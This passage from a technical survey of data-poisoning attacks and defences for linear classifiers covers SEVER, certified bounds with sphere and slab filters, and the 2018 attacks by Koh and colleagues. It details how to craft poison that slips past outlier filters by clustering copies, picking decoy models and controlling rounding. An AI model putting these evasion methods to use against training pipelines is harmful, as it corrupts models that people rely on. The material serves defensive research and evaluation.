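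Real data also tend to vary much more in a few directions than in the others, and an attacker can hide a larger shift in those directions. If the clean data have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, an attacker can shift the average by about 1.7 along it while only doubling the variance. The defender could rescale the data to make all the variances equal, but would first have to estimate the clean covariances from poisoned data. The 2017 guarantee for that task covers normally distributed data and needs about d²/ε² points, or 10¹¹ in the example.

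### SEVER: filtering by gradients

Training a classifier also involves an average. Each example has a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how its loss changes when each of the model's parameters changes slightly. Training usually stops where the gradients average about zero. For poison to have much effect on the result, its gradients must be large and point in a common direction. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) therefore applied the spectral filter to gradients:

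1. Train the model on all the data.
2. Compute each example's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each example by its squared distance along it.
4. Drop the examples with the highest scores, retrain, and repeat.

In linear regression, an example's gradient is its input multiplied by the prediction error. SEVER can therefore catch poisoned examples with modest errors if many of them have similar inputs and errors of the same sign.

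The guarantee for estimating averages carries over to gradients. If the variance of the clean gradients is at most σ² in every direction, whatever the model's parameters, SEVER returns a model whose average gradient on clean data is at most of order σ√ε, with probability 90%. For linear regression and SVMs, whose loss has no local minimum worse than the global one, a small gradient means that the loss is close to the best possible, provided the parameters stay within a bounded range. A neural network can have a small gradient and still perform poorly.

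The spam test used 4,137 training emails from the Enron collection and an attack that Koh and colleagues had designed to pass other filters. The researchers tried 96 settings of this attack against an SVM. At ε = 1%, the worst error rate was 7.3% with SEVER and between 13.4% and 20.5% with the other defences. The error rate without poison was 3%.

At ε = 3%, the worst error with SEVER rose to 13.5%. The error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks the researchers examined. The other six exploited SEVER's limit of two rounds. The first model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their loss and gradient were zero. After SEVER removed other poisoned emails, the retrained model misclassified the ones that remained, and they stood out. With a third round, the error was at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

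The regression test used a drug-design dataset with 3,084 training examples and 410 features. The attacker's goal was to make the model predict zero for every input. At ε = 10%, the mean squared error was 1.42 with SEVER and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives, compared with 1.23 on clean data. Most of the other defences did worse than no defence because they removed mainly clean examples.

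SEVER had some advantages in these tests. The researchers gave it the true ε, which determined how many examples it dropped. Although they chose the attack settings that hurt it most, they did not design a new attack around its scores. The stealthy attack of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later got past it.

The theorems don't explain SEVER's good results on such small datasets, so the experiments are separate evidence that the method works. For an SVM, the theory requires about d/ε examples, which is over 500,000 for the Enron emails at ε = 1%. Even with that many, it limits the additional loss only to order ε^(1/4), or 0.32 before constants. For linear regression, it requires about d⁵/ε² examples, or 10¹⁵ for the drug data.

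The filter itself takes little computation for small models. Finding the direction of largest variance requires repeated passes through the data but not the full covariance matrix. Lai and colleagues reported that their related method took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points with 500 features. SEVER also has to retrain the model in every round, and its gradients have one entry per parameter. For a neural network with a billion parameters and a million training examples, the gradients contain 10¹⁵ numbers in total. One way to avoid this computation is to filter on the network's internal features instead, as the "spectral signatures" defence against backdoors did in 2018.

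The guarantee also covers only the average loss, so it does not rule out targeted attacks.

### Filtering once for many models

SEVER needs to know which model the defender will train. Someone who publishes a dataset usually doesn't know what others will do with it. Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov (2025), in *LARP*, studied how to filter a dataset once for a whole set of learners. Their goal is the filter F that minimises

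max R(l, F)

where R(l, F) is the error of learner l after training on the filtered data, and the maximum runs over all the learners in the set. The publisher still has to specify this set in advance.

A single filter cannot always protect everyone. Minchev and colleagues constructed a case where a suitable filter reduces one learner's error to order ε², but every possible filter leaves some other learner with a large error. They also proved a positive result for users who estimate an average by Huber's method, which limits the influence of deviations beyond a cutoff δ. A small δ gives nearly the median and a very large one the mean. If the clean data are normal and the publisher trims both ends, the worst squared error among the users is at most of order

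σ²(ε² + 1/n) + δ²

where δ is the largest cutoff any of them uses. For a user who takes the plain mean, δ is infinite and the theorem promises nothing. The bound is also the same however much the publisher trims, which suggests that it is loose.

The experiments measured how much a shared filter raises the learners' errors on average compared with the best filter for each learner. They used Adult, a table of census records, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 30% of the labels corrupted at random. The filter trained a scoring model and dropped the examples with the highest loss. Dropping 25% of the data removed over 75% of the corrupted examples, so at most 10% of the remaining labels were corrupted.

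On CIFAR-10, eight neural networks reached between 52% and 62.5% accuracy without a filter and about 67% with individually chosen filters. Sharing one filter instead raised their errors by a relative 2.2% on average, which lowered accuracy by only about 0.7 percentage points. On Adult, where the learners ranged from decision-tree methods to neural networks, errors rose by 1.4%. The increase generally grew with the number of different learners but depended little on dataset size. Minchev and colleagues therefore argue that for large datasets, users can save more by sharing the cost of filtering than they lose in accuracy.

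These figures apply to random label errors, which tend to have a high loss. An attacker who knew the published filter could choose poison with a low loss under its scoring model, and everyone who relied on the filtered dataset would then train on the poison.

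## Certifying a filter against every attack, 2017

Robust statistics gives bounds with unspecified constants, but a developer with one dataset and one simple filter needs a numerical limit on the error that the worst possible poison could cause. Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to compute this limit under two assumptions. The same computation produces an actual attack, so the developer can check how far the limit exceeds the error that attack causes.

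### The sphere and the slab

Steinhardt and colleagues applied their method to two filters for data with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Write μ(y) for the centroid of class y, the average of its inputs, and μ(−y) for the centroid of the other class. The sphere filter keeps an example (x, y) if

‖x − μ(y)‖ ≤ r

that is, if x lies within a distance r of the centroid of the class on its label. The slab filter looks only at the line through the two centroids and keeps the example if

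|⟨x − μ(y), μ(y) − μ(−y)⟩| ≤ s

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Here it equals the distance of x from its own centroid, measured along the line through the two centroids, times the distance between them. The defender chooses r and s for each class, for example so that 30% of the data lie outside.

Suppose the centroid of class "red" is at (0, 0) and that of "blue" is at (4, 0), with r = 5 and s = 4. An example labelled red at (3, 0) passes the sphere, but its slab score is 3 × 4 = 12, so the slab removes it. An example labelled red at (0, 20) has a slab score of zero, so only the sphere removes it. The slab restricts movement towards the other class, while the sphere restricts movement in every direction but less tightly. Steinhardt and colleagues used both filters, so the feasible set contains only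 examples that pass both.

The 2017 analysis began with an oracle filter, whose feasible set (the data points it accepts) the attacker cannot change. The same is true of some filters that a defender can actually build, such as one that accepts only documents written with words from an approved list.

### Reducing every attack to a single point

Take n clean examples and a set P of up to εn poisoned ones that pass the filter. Let C(θ) be the average loss of the model θ on the clean examples. The derivation has three steps:

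1. If the clean training set is large enough, the loss on new data is about C(θ).
2. A loss is never negative, so adding the losses on the poison can only increase the total:

 C(θ) ≤ C(θ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

 where the sum runs over P.
3. If the filter removes no important clean examples, the defender trains on nearly the same data as in this total, and the trained model is the θ that minimises it.

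The worst test loss that any attack can cause is therefore at most about

M = max over P of min over θ of [C(θ) + (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)]

There are far too many possible sets P to try them all. Swapping the maximum and the minimum avoids this search, and it can raise the result but never lower it, because it gives the attacker the advantage of choosing last. The attacker now chooses the poison after seeing the model, whereas in M the defender fits the model after seeing the poison.

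With the model fixed, the poisoned examples no longer interact through training, and each simply adds its own loss. The attacker then cannot do better than to put all εn examples at the one permitted point with the highest loss. So for every model θ, M is at most

U(θ) = C(θ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y)

where the maximum runs over the feasible set. Any θ gives a valid bound, and the defender looks for the θ that gives the lowest. With the SVM's hinge loss, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1. A bound of 0.07 on the average loss therefore also limits the error rate to 7%.

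For example, suppose the model is f(x) = wx, all clean examples of class +1 lie at x = 2, and all those of class −1 lie at x = −2. If the filter keeps examples within 1 of their class centroid, w = 1 gives every permitted example a loss of zero. The bound U is then 0, so no amount of poison that passes the filter can do any harm.

If the filter allows a distance of 3, the attacker can place examples labelled +1 at x = −1. For ε = 30%, the lowest U is now 0.45, at w = 0.5. But a model with w = 0.5 still classifies all the clean examples correctly, and the 0.45 comes entirely from its loss on the poison, which step 2 added. The bound is close to the real damage only when the trained model fits the poison well.

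### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

The search for the lowest U also builds the attack:

1. Start with a model whose parameters are all zero.
2. Find the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model, and add it to the attack.
3. Compute U for the current model, and record it if it is the lowest so far.
4. Change the model slightly to reduce its loss on the clean data and on the example just found.
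5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack contains εn examples.

The lowest recorded U is an upper bound on M. Training a model from scratch on the clean data and the collected attack gives a lower bound, because M is the worst case over all attacks. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that, for convex losses (those with no local minimum worse than the global one), the two bounds converge as the number of steps grows. The model updates follow an online-learning rule that, over many steps, does almost as well as the best fixed model would have done against the same examples, so retraining on those examples cannot bring the loss far below U. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn), ignoring constants.

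Step 2 is easy for a linear model with the sphere and slab filters. The most harmful example with label y is the permitted x that makes y·f(x) smallest, and standard software finds it quickly. The gradient attack by Biggio and colleagues can get stuck at a point that is only locally the most harmful, but this attack does not.

### Results when the filter knows the true centroids

Steinhardt and colleagues tested SVMs on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish, which a pretrained neural network converted into 2,048 features). They also used two text datasets with one feature per word, the Enron emails and IMDB (reviews labelled positive or negative).

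| | Training examples | Features | Error without poison | Poison budget | Highest error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 1% | 30% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | 30% | at most 4% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 3% | 23% |

For the image datasets, the certified limits on error were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. If the assumptions hold, an attacker who adds about 3,900 images to MNIST-1-7 cannot push the error past 7%. This is because the filter permits only examples that a good model can fit without getting much worse on the clean data. By the formula for U, if U is at most 0.1 and ε is 0.3, the worst permitted example has a loss of at most a third. A loss below 1 means a correct classification, so a single linear model gives every permitted example its assigned label.

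The computed attack put most of its poison near one point on the edge of the feasible set. It did more damage than either a gradient attack or copies of clean examples with flipped labels.

On IMDB, 750 fake reviews nearly doubled the error even though the filter used the true centroids. The filter may be weaker than this result suggests. Word counts must be whole numbers, but the search for the worst permitted review ignored this at first, and rounding the results changes their distance from the centroid. Koh and colleagues point out that the 2017 attack left a safety margin to keep the rounded reviews inside the sphere, which made it less effective. Their own improved attacks reached 29% error. The computed bounds for IMDB and Enron were also well above the damage from the attacks, so the method did not determine the worst case precisely for text.

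Müller and colleagues ruled out both filters as viable defences, citing the failure on IMDB. That conclusion is too broad, because the same filters protected the image datasets well, but a developer shouldn't rely on them without testing them on the particular dataset.

### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate assumes that clean training loss predicts test loss. An attacker could violate this assumption with poison that makes the model overfit, so that it still does well on the clean training examples but badly on new ones. Regularisation, the penalty on complicated models, limits this. If the parameters have length at most ρ and the inputs length at most R, the difference between the two losses is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

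ρR · (2/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)))

For 13,007 examples and 95% confidence, this is about 0.03 times ρR, so it is small only if the regularisation keeps ρR small.

Later attacks on Dogfish, which has fewer training images than features, show that the risk is real. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues added 3% poison and trained the model without a filter, using weaker regularisation than Koh and colleagues had used. The poisoned model misclassified 6.5% of the clean training images but 31.8% of the test images, which the attacker had seen in advance.

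The certificate also assumes that the clean examples the filter removes hardly matter. This is plausible when the classes form compact groups, but less so when a filter drops 30% of the data and the dataset contains small, unusual groups.

The defender needs clean data to compute the certificate. Someone with a clean copy of the training set could just train on it, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the method to assess a filter while designing it. For example, the developer of an image classifier could test a filter on several trusted image datasets before using it on untrusted images. A good result increases confidence in the design but doesn't guarantee anything about the deployed system.

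A high bound does not prove that a dataset is vulnerable. Without a filter, Suya and colleagues computed approximate limits of 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish at a budget of 3%. The best attacks they counted reached only 3.6% on MNIST-1-7 and, after allowing for the overfitting just described, 8.7% on Dogfish. The true worst case could lie anywhere between the attack results and the limits.

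The bound holds only for convex losses, which excludes most neural networks. The derivation assumes that training always finds the best model, but with a non-convex loss the attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) removes this restriction by analysing the training steps. After each step, methods of this kind calculate a region that must contain the model's parameters whatever the poison was. The region is usually larger than it needs to be. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this by writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem, for a fixed starting point and data order.

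The 2017 attacker also had to choose all the poison before training began. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, studied attackers who watch a model as it learns from a stream of user feedback and adapt each poisoned example to its current state. They computed limits on the long-run damage these attackers can do to linear classifiers that update after every example. In tests that included MNIST-1-7 with 1% to 5% poison, every attack they tried did less damage than the limit.

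### When poison moves the filter

How far an attacker can shift a data-dependent filter depends on the poisoned class. Suppose a class makes up a share q of the clean data, and the attacker puts all the poison at one point with that class's label. If the radius r stays fixed and the poison must lie within r of the shifted centroid, the centroid can move by at most

r · ε/q

The case q = 1 is Kloft and Laskov's limit for a detector with a single centroid. With two equal classes, the centroid can move by 0.6r if ε = 30% and by 0.1r if ε = 5%.

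Moving the centroid also turns the slab, because the line between the centroids changes direction. In the earlier example, with red at (0, 0), blue at (4, 0), r = 5 and s = 4, suppose the attacker puts poison labelled red at (6, 5), beyond the blue centroid. The oracle filter removes it easily, since it lies 7.8 from the red centroid and has a slab score of 24. The filter that estimates its centroids gives these results:

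| | Red centroid | Distance of the poison | Slab score of the poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 5% | (0.55, 0.45) | 7.1 | 16.8 | removed |
| ε = 30% | (2.25, 1.88) | 4.9 | 0.7 | kept |

At 30%, the line from the red centroid to the blue one is almost perpendicular to the direction of the poison. The slab therefore hardly restricts the poison, and the sphere has moved with the centroid. If the attacker puts all the poison at one point, examples labelled red can pass both filters as far as 7.6 units toward blue, almost twice the distance to the blue centroid. At 5%, the limit is 1.8 units, which is still on the red side of the midpoint.

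Steinhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. At ε = 30%, their attack raised the test error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and to 22% on Dogfish, far above the limits for the oracle filter. Both datasets remained safe at ε up to 5%. The highest training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12.

The evidence for safety at 5% is weaker than the certificate for the oracle filter. Poisoned examples now affect each other through the centroids, so putting them all at one point is not always the best attack. For SVMs, two distinct points in each class are enough, and standard software can find the best positions once the attacker has decided how to divide the poison among the four points. Steinhardt and colleagues tried many random divisions and kept the most harmful, so they may have missed the worst one. The proof that the bound and the attack approach each other also no longer applies.

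Koh and colleagues confirmed that these filters are stable when the attacker's budget is small. With at most 3% poison, the centroids moved so little that attacks designed as though the filter were fixed still worked. Attackers seldom control 30% of a whole training set, but the relevant share is the one within a class. If a class makes up 10% of the clean data, a total budget of 5% lets the attacker move that class's centroid by half the radius. A defender should therefore check the budget for each class.

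A defender can also compute the centroids from a small trusted dataset that the attacker cannot change, and keep them fixed. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) studied sphere and slab filters built this way from clean starting data. These filters come close to an oracle filter if the trusted data are representative, but they become outdated when honest data change.

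### Why some datasets are easier to poison

Even the oracle filter failed on IMDB at a tenth of the budget that MNIST-1-7 withstood. Steinhardt and colleagues attributed this to IMDB's many irrelevant features. A word such as "Tuesday" has little to do with whether a review is positive, but its presence or absence still adds to the distance between a review and its centroid. The defender has to enlarge the sphere to keep the clean reviews, although the extra words do not move the two centroids apart. The attacker can use all the extra room in a few harmful directions, and the slab limits only one direction. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) reports that reducing the number of dimensions helped against poisoning in experiments with linear classifiers on artificial data and images.

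Suya and colleagues analysed the differences between datasets more systematically. They began with a single feature, two equally common classes with normal distributions, and a classifier defined only by a threshold and which side of it counts as positive. The best attack puts all its poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. This either moves the threshold or, if the range and the amount of poison are large enough, reverses the classifier. If the class means are two standard deviations apart, reversal raises the error from 16% to 84%. Reversal becomes harder as the classes move apart, because a reversed classifier then has a much higher loss on the clean data.

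For many features, they measured three quantities along the direction that the clean model uses to separate the classes: the distance between the class averages (separation), the standard deviation within the classes (spread), and the length of the range open to poison (size). Putting the clean model into U gives a simple bound for the hinge loss:

error ≤ clean loss + ε · (1 + size)

Well-separated, compact classes have a low clean loss, and a small permitted range limits the second term. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the best attacks with 3% poison increased the error of an SVM without a filter.

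| | Error without poison | Increase | Separation/spread | Separation/size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

IMDB fits the pattern, with ratios of 2.57 and 0.002. A low error on clean data does not mean a dataset is safe from poisoning. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but poison still raised it by 33 points. The Adult figures call for some caution, because the researchers computed the ratios only on examples that the clean model classified correctly. On all the Adult test data, separation was 1.45 times the spread.

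The same measurements help explain why the sphere and slab filters work better on some datasets than on others. A filter can limit where an attacker places poison, but it cannot separate classes that overlap. On Enron, the filters raised separation/size from 0.01 to 0.11 but left separation/spread at 1.18, and poison increased the error by 25.6 points, compared with 31.9 without them. On Dogfish, where the classes lie further apart, the filters cut the increase from 8.7 to 4.3 points. On MNIST-1-7 with 10% poison, they cut it from 7.7 to 1.0.

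These are correlations across a handful of datasets, and the ratios do not predict the exact damage. Suya and colleagues also varied the features on a single task, training linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships with features from neural networks of different quality. They limited the poison to the range of the clean values. Better networks increased both ratios, and the damage from poison fell as the ratios rose, with a correlation of −0.98. A developer may therefore gain more from better features than from a stricter filter, as long as the network that produces them was trained on clean data.

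## Attacks designed to pass the filter, from 2018

A certificate proves a limit on the damage that poisoning can do, but only for one dataset and one filter. Most filters in common use have no certificate, so a defender can only test them against the strongest attack available. In 2018, Koh and colleagues designed attacks in which the same poisoned examples had to get past five quite different filters.

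### Five filters

Each filter gives every example (x, y) a score and drops the 5% of each class with the highest scores.

| Filter | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | distance from the centroid of the class | ‖x − μ(y)‖ |
| Slab | distance from that centroid along the line between the two centroids | absolute value of ⟨x − μ(y), μ(+1) − μ(−1)⟩ |
| Loss | how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example | ℓ(θ₀; x, y) |
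| Subspace | the part of the example that lies outside the main directions of the data | ‖x − BBᵀx‖ |
| Neighbour | distance to the fifth nearest example | ‖x − x₅‖ |

Here θ₀ is the model trained before any filtering, and x₅ is the fifth nearest neighbour of x. The columns of B are the few directions that best describe the data, so BBᵀx is the part of x that lies along them. All five filters compute their statistics from data that include the poison.

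The attacker could add at most 3% poison, which is 124 messages for the Enron emails. A filter that drops 5% of the data would remove about 213 messages, enough to include all the poison if the filter ranked it as the most unusual. Koh and colleagues ran the filters one at a time and judged each attack by the filter that limited it most.

### Why poison in a group looks normal

An example's unusualness score depends on the other examples, some of which the attacker supplies. This makes the neighbour filter easy to fool. If an attacker adds six copies of a poisoned example, each copy has five neighbours at distance zero and gets the lowest possible score, however far it is from the clean data.

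Grouping also helps poisoned examples pass the subspace and loss filters, though less reliably. Suppose a poisoned example has a component of length a in a direction where the clean data vary little. One copy adds a² to the data's total squared length in that direction, and 124 copies add 124a². That may be enough to make the direction one of those in B, and the copies then get low scores. Fitting one odd example barely reduces the total loss of the loss filter's model, but if the model fits one of 124 copies, it fits them all.

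The sphere and slab filters depend on class averages, which 3% poison barely moves. Koh and colleagues attacked these filters by adding constraints to the two-level problem of 2012, limiting the search for the most harmful poison to points inside the feasible set. To simplify the problem, they assumed that the filter drops no clean examples, which favours the defender because a cleverer attacker might cause the filter to drop useful ones. They also computed the feasible set only once, from the clean data. This weakened the attack only slightly, since recomputing the set as the poison moved raised the Enron error by only a few more percentage points.

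For text, the attacker must also round the search's results to whole word counts. Rounding 0.1 up to 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise down to 0, keeps the average the same but moves the message farther from the origin. A message with a count of 0.1 for each of 1,000 words lies about 3.2 from the origin. After rounding, it contains about 100 of the words once each and lies about 10 away, so the sphere filter may now catch it. Koh and colleagues avoided this by constraining the expected distance after rounding. They also used each rounded message two or three times to keep the poison close together.

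### Two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the poison at a few points need not weaken an attack on a two-class SVM or logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smoother loss. If an attacker can produce a model with m poisoned examples, they can produce the same model with at most m examples at just two distinct points, one for each label. The theorem assumes a fixed feasible set that is convex for each label, meaning that the average of any permitted points with the same label is also permitted.

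For an SVM, copies of a single point can replace several different poisoned examples without changing the trained model. Training stops where the gradients of all the examples and of the penalty on complicated models add up to zero, so poison affects the model only through the sum of its gradients. With the hinge loss, an example's gradient is −y·x if y·f(x) is below 1 and zero if it is above 1. Suppose three poisoned examples labelled +1 lie at (0, 4), (2, 0) and (4, 2), and f(x) is below 1 for each of them under the trained model. Their gradients add up to (−6, −6). Their average, (2, 2), is also permitted because the set of allowed points is convex, and f is below 1 there because f is linear. Three copies of the average therefore give the same sum, and training ends at the same model.

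For logistic regression, the gradients have unequal weights, and each of the two points is a weighted average. The theorem may require a fractional number of copies, which the attacker has to round. With k classes, k(k − 1) points are enough, which is 90 for the ten digits of MNIST.

Four of the five filters have convex feasible sets, and the fifth, the neighbour filter, lets copies through anyway. The sets aren't fixed, since the filters are fitted to the poison too, but gathering the poison in one place tends to shift them in the attacker's favour. The theorem also means the search takes much less computation, because the attacker has to find two good positions instead of 124.

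### Three ways to find the two points

The influence attack descends from the 2012 gradient attack on SVMs. It computes how the loss on the test set changes when a poisoned point x moves slightly:

−gᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x

The last factor is the change in the poison's pull on the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse converts that change into a shift of the trained parameters. The first factor, g, is the gradient of the test loss and converts the shift into extra loss. The attack repeatedly moves the point in the most harmful direction and, if the point leaves the feasible set, returns it to the nearest permitted position. The calculation with H is slow when the model has thousands of parameters, and the search can get stuck, as in the 2012 attack.

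The KKT attack avoids this calculation by choosing the outcome first. The attacker picks a bad model, called the decoy, and looks for poison that would make training stop there. (The name comes from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe where an optimisation problem can have its solution.) Let G be the average gradient of the clean data at the decoy, including the penalty. If the attacker spends ε₊ of the budget on the point x₊ labelled +1 and ε₋ on the point x₋ labelled −1, the attack minimises

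‖G − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖²

over permitted points with y·f(x) at most 1 under the decoy. If the minimum is zero, all the gradients cancel and the defender will train exactly the decoy. Once the attacker has divided the budget between the two labels, standard software finds the best points quickly, so Koh and colleagues simply tried seven divisions.

A useful decoy does badly on test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well, since otherwise 3% poison could not make training produce it. Koh and colleagues made candidate decoys by adding copies of test examples with flipped labels to the clean data and training on the mixture. For Enron, they made 99 candidates and kept the 48 most promising. The decoy also helps the poison pass the loss filter, because the attacker knows roughly which model the defender will end up with and can require the poison to have a low loss under it.

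The min-max attack extends the algorithm behind the 2017 certificate, which repeatedly adds the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model. At a small budget, that algorithm tends to pick examples that no model can fit together with the clean data. These examples have little effect on training, and the loss filter removes them. The improved attack adds only examples whose loss under a decoy model is at most 0.25, and these move the trained model towards the decoy. The attack uses training loss in place of test loss, so it works only for indiscriminate poisoning, whereas the influence and KKT attacks can also target chosen inputs.

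### What the attacks achieved

The table gives the error of an SVM under 3% poison, with the filter that limited each attack most.

| | Enron | IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

Koh and colleagues give an Enron error of 21% in their text but 23% in a figure caption for the version of the influence attack that keeps recomputing the feasible set. The KKT attack's speed may matter more than these differences, because an attacker who needs less than a minute per attempt can try many decoys.

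Poisoning did much less damage on the image datasets, as the 2017 certificate had suggested. The influence attack raised the Dogfish error from 1% to 8% and hardly affected MNIST-1-7. These results could also mean that the attack was weak, since at a budget of 30% it raised the MNIST-1-7 error by only 7.5 percentage points, while the 2017 attack, designed to turn the slab, had raised it by 39. On all ten MNIST digits, where the slab's line between two centroids does not directly apply, the min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% to at least 13.7% against the sphere and loss filters.

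Suya and colleagues later tested the three attacks and a fourth on linear models without filters. They criticised earlier evaluations, including the one by Koh and colleagues, for generating some invalid poisoned points. In their tests, the four attacks were about equally effective on most datasets, but the damage varied greatly between datasets. The difference between Enron and MNIST-1-7 is therefore less likely to be an artifact of one attack method.

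Older attacks did far worse against the five filters. Koh and colleagues strengthened the older gradient attack by keeping its poison inside the sphere and slab, but it still couldn't raise the Enron error above about 10%. Its poisoned points lay far apart, so other filters caught many of them. The 2017 algorithm also reached only 10.0% against the loss filter, even with the improved rounding. Koh and colleagues describe it as defeated. That overstates the filter's success, since 10% is more than three times the error without poison.

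Some filters helped much more than others. Without the sphere, an attacker could place poison arbitrarily far away and change the model at will. The slab lowered the error under attack by a few points on every dataset. On Dogfish with 1% poison, the influence attack reached 8% error without the slab and 5% with it. The loss filter lowered the error on Enron by a few points, mainly because rounding sometimes happened to give a poisoned email a high loss. The neighbour and subspace filters did nothing to weaken these attacks, though the subspace filter was one of those that caught the scattered poison of the older, cruder gradient attack.

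### Simple countermeasures

A defender might drop repeated examples, since the attack uses so many copies. The attacker can then add a little random noise to each copy, which keeps the copies close enough together to pass the other filters. For text, the random rounding already makes the copies differ. Tightening the loss filter does not help much either, because the attacker can design poison that has a low loss under the model the filter uses.

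Stronger regularisation limits how far any single example can move the model, but in tests by Koh and colleagues it generally increased the error when the defender used the sphere filter. They varied the defender's penalty weight λ between 0.009 and 0.9 while the attacker assumed 0.09. The filter let the same poison through each time, so the change must have come from training. A heavily penalised model has more trouble fitting both the poisoned group and the clean data, and it makes more errors on new emails when it fits the clean data less well. Weakening the penalty to 0.009 kept the error from the influence attack below 10%, but the error from the min-max attack still reached 22%. Stronger regularisation sometimes helped the loss filter, because it changed the model enough that some of the poison no longer fitted it.

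In 2019, Demontis and colleagues found the opposite for image classifiers without a filter. Attacks worked better when the defender used less regularisation. The classifiers had few training images relative to the number of pixels, with only about 500 images in one case. With so little data, less regularisation probably leads to more of the overfitting that made the unfiltered Dogfish data vulnerable. Because the two results conflict, a defender can't assume that more regularisation is safer.

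The attacks weaken moderately when the attacker does not know the test data. Koh and colleagues first assumed that the attacker knew the test emails, then repeated the Enron attacks using the training emails instead. The error fell from 23.7% to 19.0% under the min-max attack, from 22.6% to 16.5% under the KKT attack, and from 18.3% to 10.9% under the influence attack. They did not test an attacker who lacks the training emails but has similar ones. They expected the substitution to matter little with a large dataset, because the attacks use the clean data mainly through an average gradient.

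They also tested attacks based on wrong guesses about the learner. In one test, the defender stopped training after a single pass through the data. In another, the defender used logistic regression while the attacker had planned for an SVM. The attacks remained effective against every filter except the loss filter, which reduced the damage significantly. The loss filter's scores depend on the exact model the defender trains, so a wrong guess about the learner affects the attacker's predictions of them first. An attacker can allow for this by requiring a lower loss under the decoy, though the attack would probably do less damage.

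Keeping the choice of filter secret may not help much, because a stealthy attack on regression models by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues got past several defences without targeting any specific one.

### How realistic the attacker was

The attacker in the main tests had advantages that a real one would seldom have. Koh and colleagues chose the best decoy and the best division of the budget by measuring error on the actual test emails. They also set the defender's λ using clean data, whereas a real defender would have to use poisoned data and might choose a different value. Tests run without access to the test emails show that the first advantage accounts for part of the damage but not most of it.

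Control over the labels is harder to obtain. The attacks may need poison with both labels, and the examples need not look correctly labelled to a person. A spammer without reporting accounts can normally count on only the "spam" label. When Koh and colleagues instead restricted the contents, letting the attacker add only real test emails with flipped labels, 3% poison raised the error by just 2 points against the sphere filter. When the attacker could choose the contents, the poisoned emails were only lists of word counts, which might not correspond to any grammatical text. The results therefore apply to automatic filters on datasets too large for anyone to read.

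The 3% limit may be too low for some systems. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that much industrial data comes from networked sensors made by a few suppliers, so an attacker who finds one vulnerability can compromise many sensors with little extra effort. Such an attacker may prefer many slightly wrong readings to a few extreme ones, since a defender who notices the attack can discard the whole training set. The 2018 attacks also risked being noticed. Their poison passed the filters, but someone looking for groups of similar emails could still notice 124 nearly identical ones.

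### Filtering by density

Part of the problem is that the hinge loss has no upper limit, so a small group of badly fitted examples can pull hard on the model. A learner that simply minimised the number of training errors would be safer. Suppose the best possible model misclassifies a share E of the n clean examples. Counting the poison, it makes at most (E + ε)n errors. The model with the fewest errors overall cannot make more than that, so its error rate on the clean training examples is at most

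E + ε

With 3% poison, the training error could therefore rise by no more than 3 percentage points. But finding the model with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, and training with a loss that approximates the number of errors can get stuck in a bad local minimum.

Ding, Yang and Huang (2020), in *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks*, found a similar obstacle to trimming. They considered a defender who drops a given number of examples to leave the widest possible empty strip between the classes. Choosing which examples to drop is NP-complete even in the simplest version, where one class is a single point, so probably no efficient method always solves it.

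They therefore studied a filter that looks for groups. It uses DBSCAN, a clustering method from 1996 with two settings, a radius r and a minimum count:

1. Call an example a core point if more than the minimum number of examples lie within r of it.
2. Link core points that lie within r of each other, so that chains of links form clusters.
3. Add any other example within r of a core point to that point's cluster.
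4. Keep only the largest cluster in each class and drop everything else.

A tight group of poisoned points far from the clean data passes the neighbour filter, but the clustering filter removes it because it forms a small cluster of its own. The clustering filter also removes a genuine subgroup that is set apart from the rest of its class.

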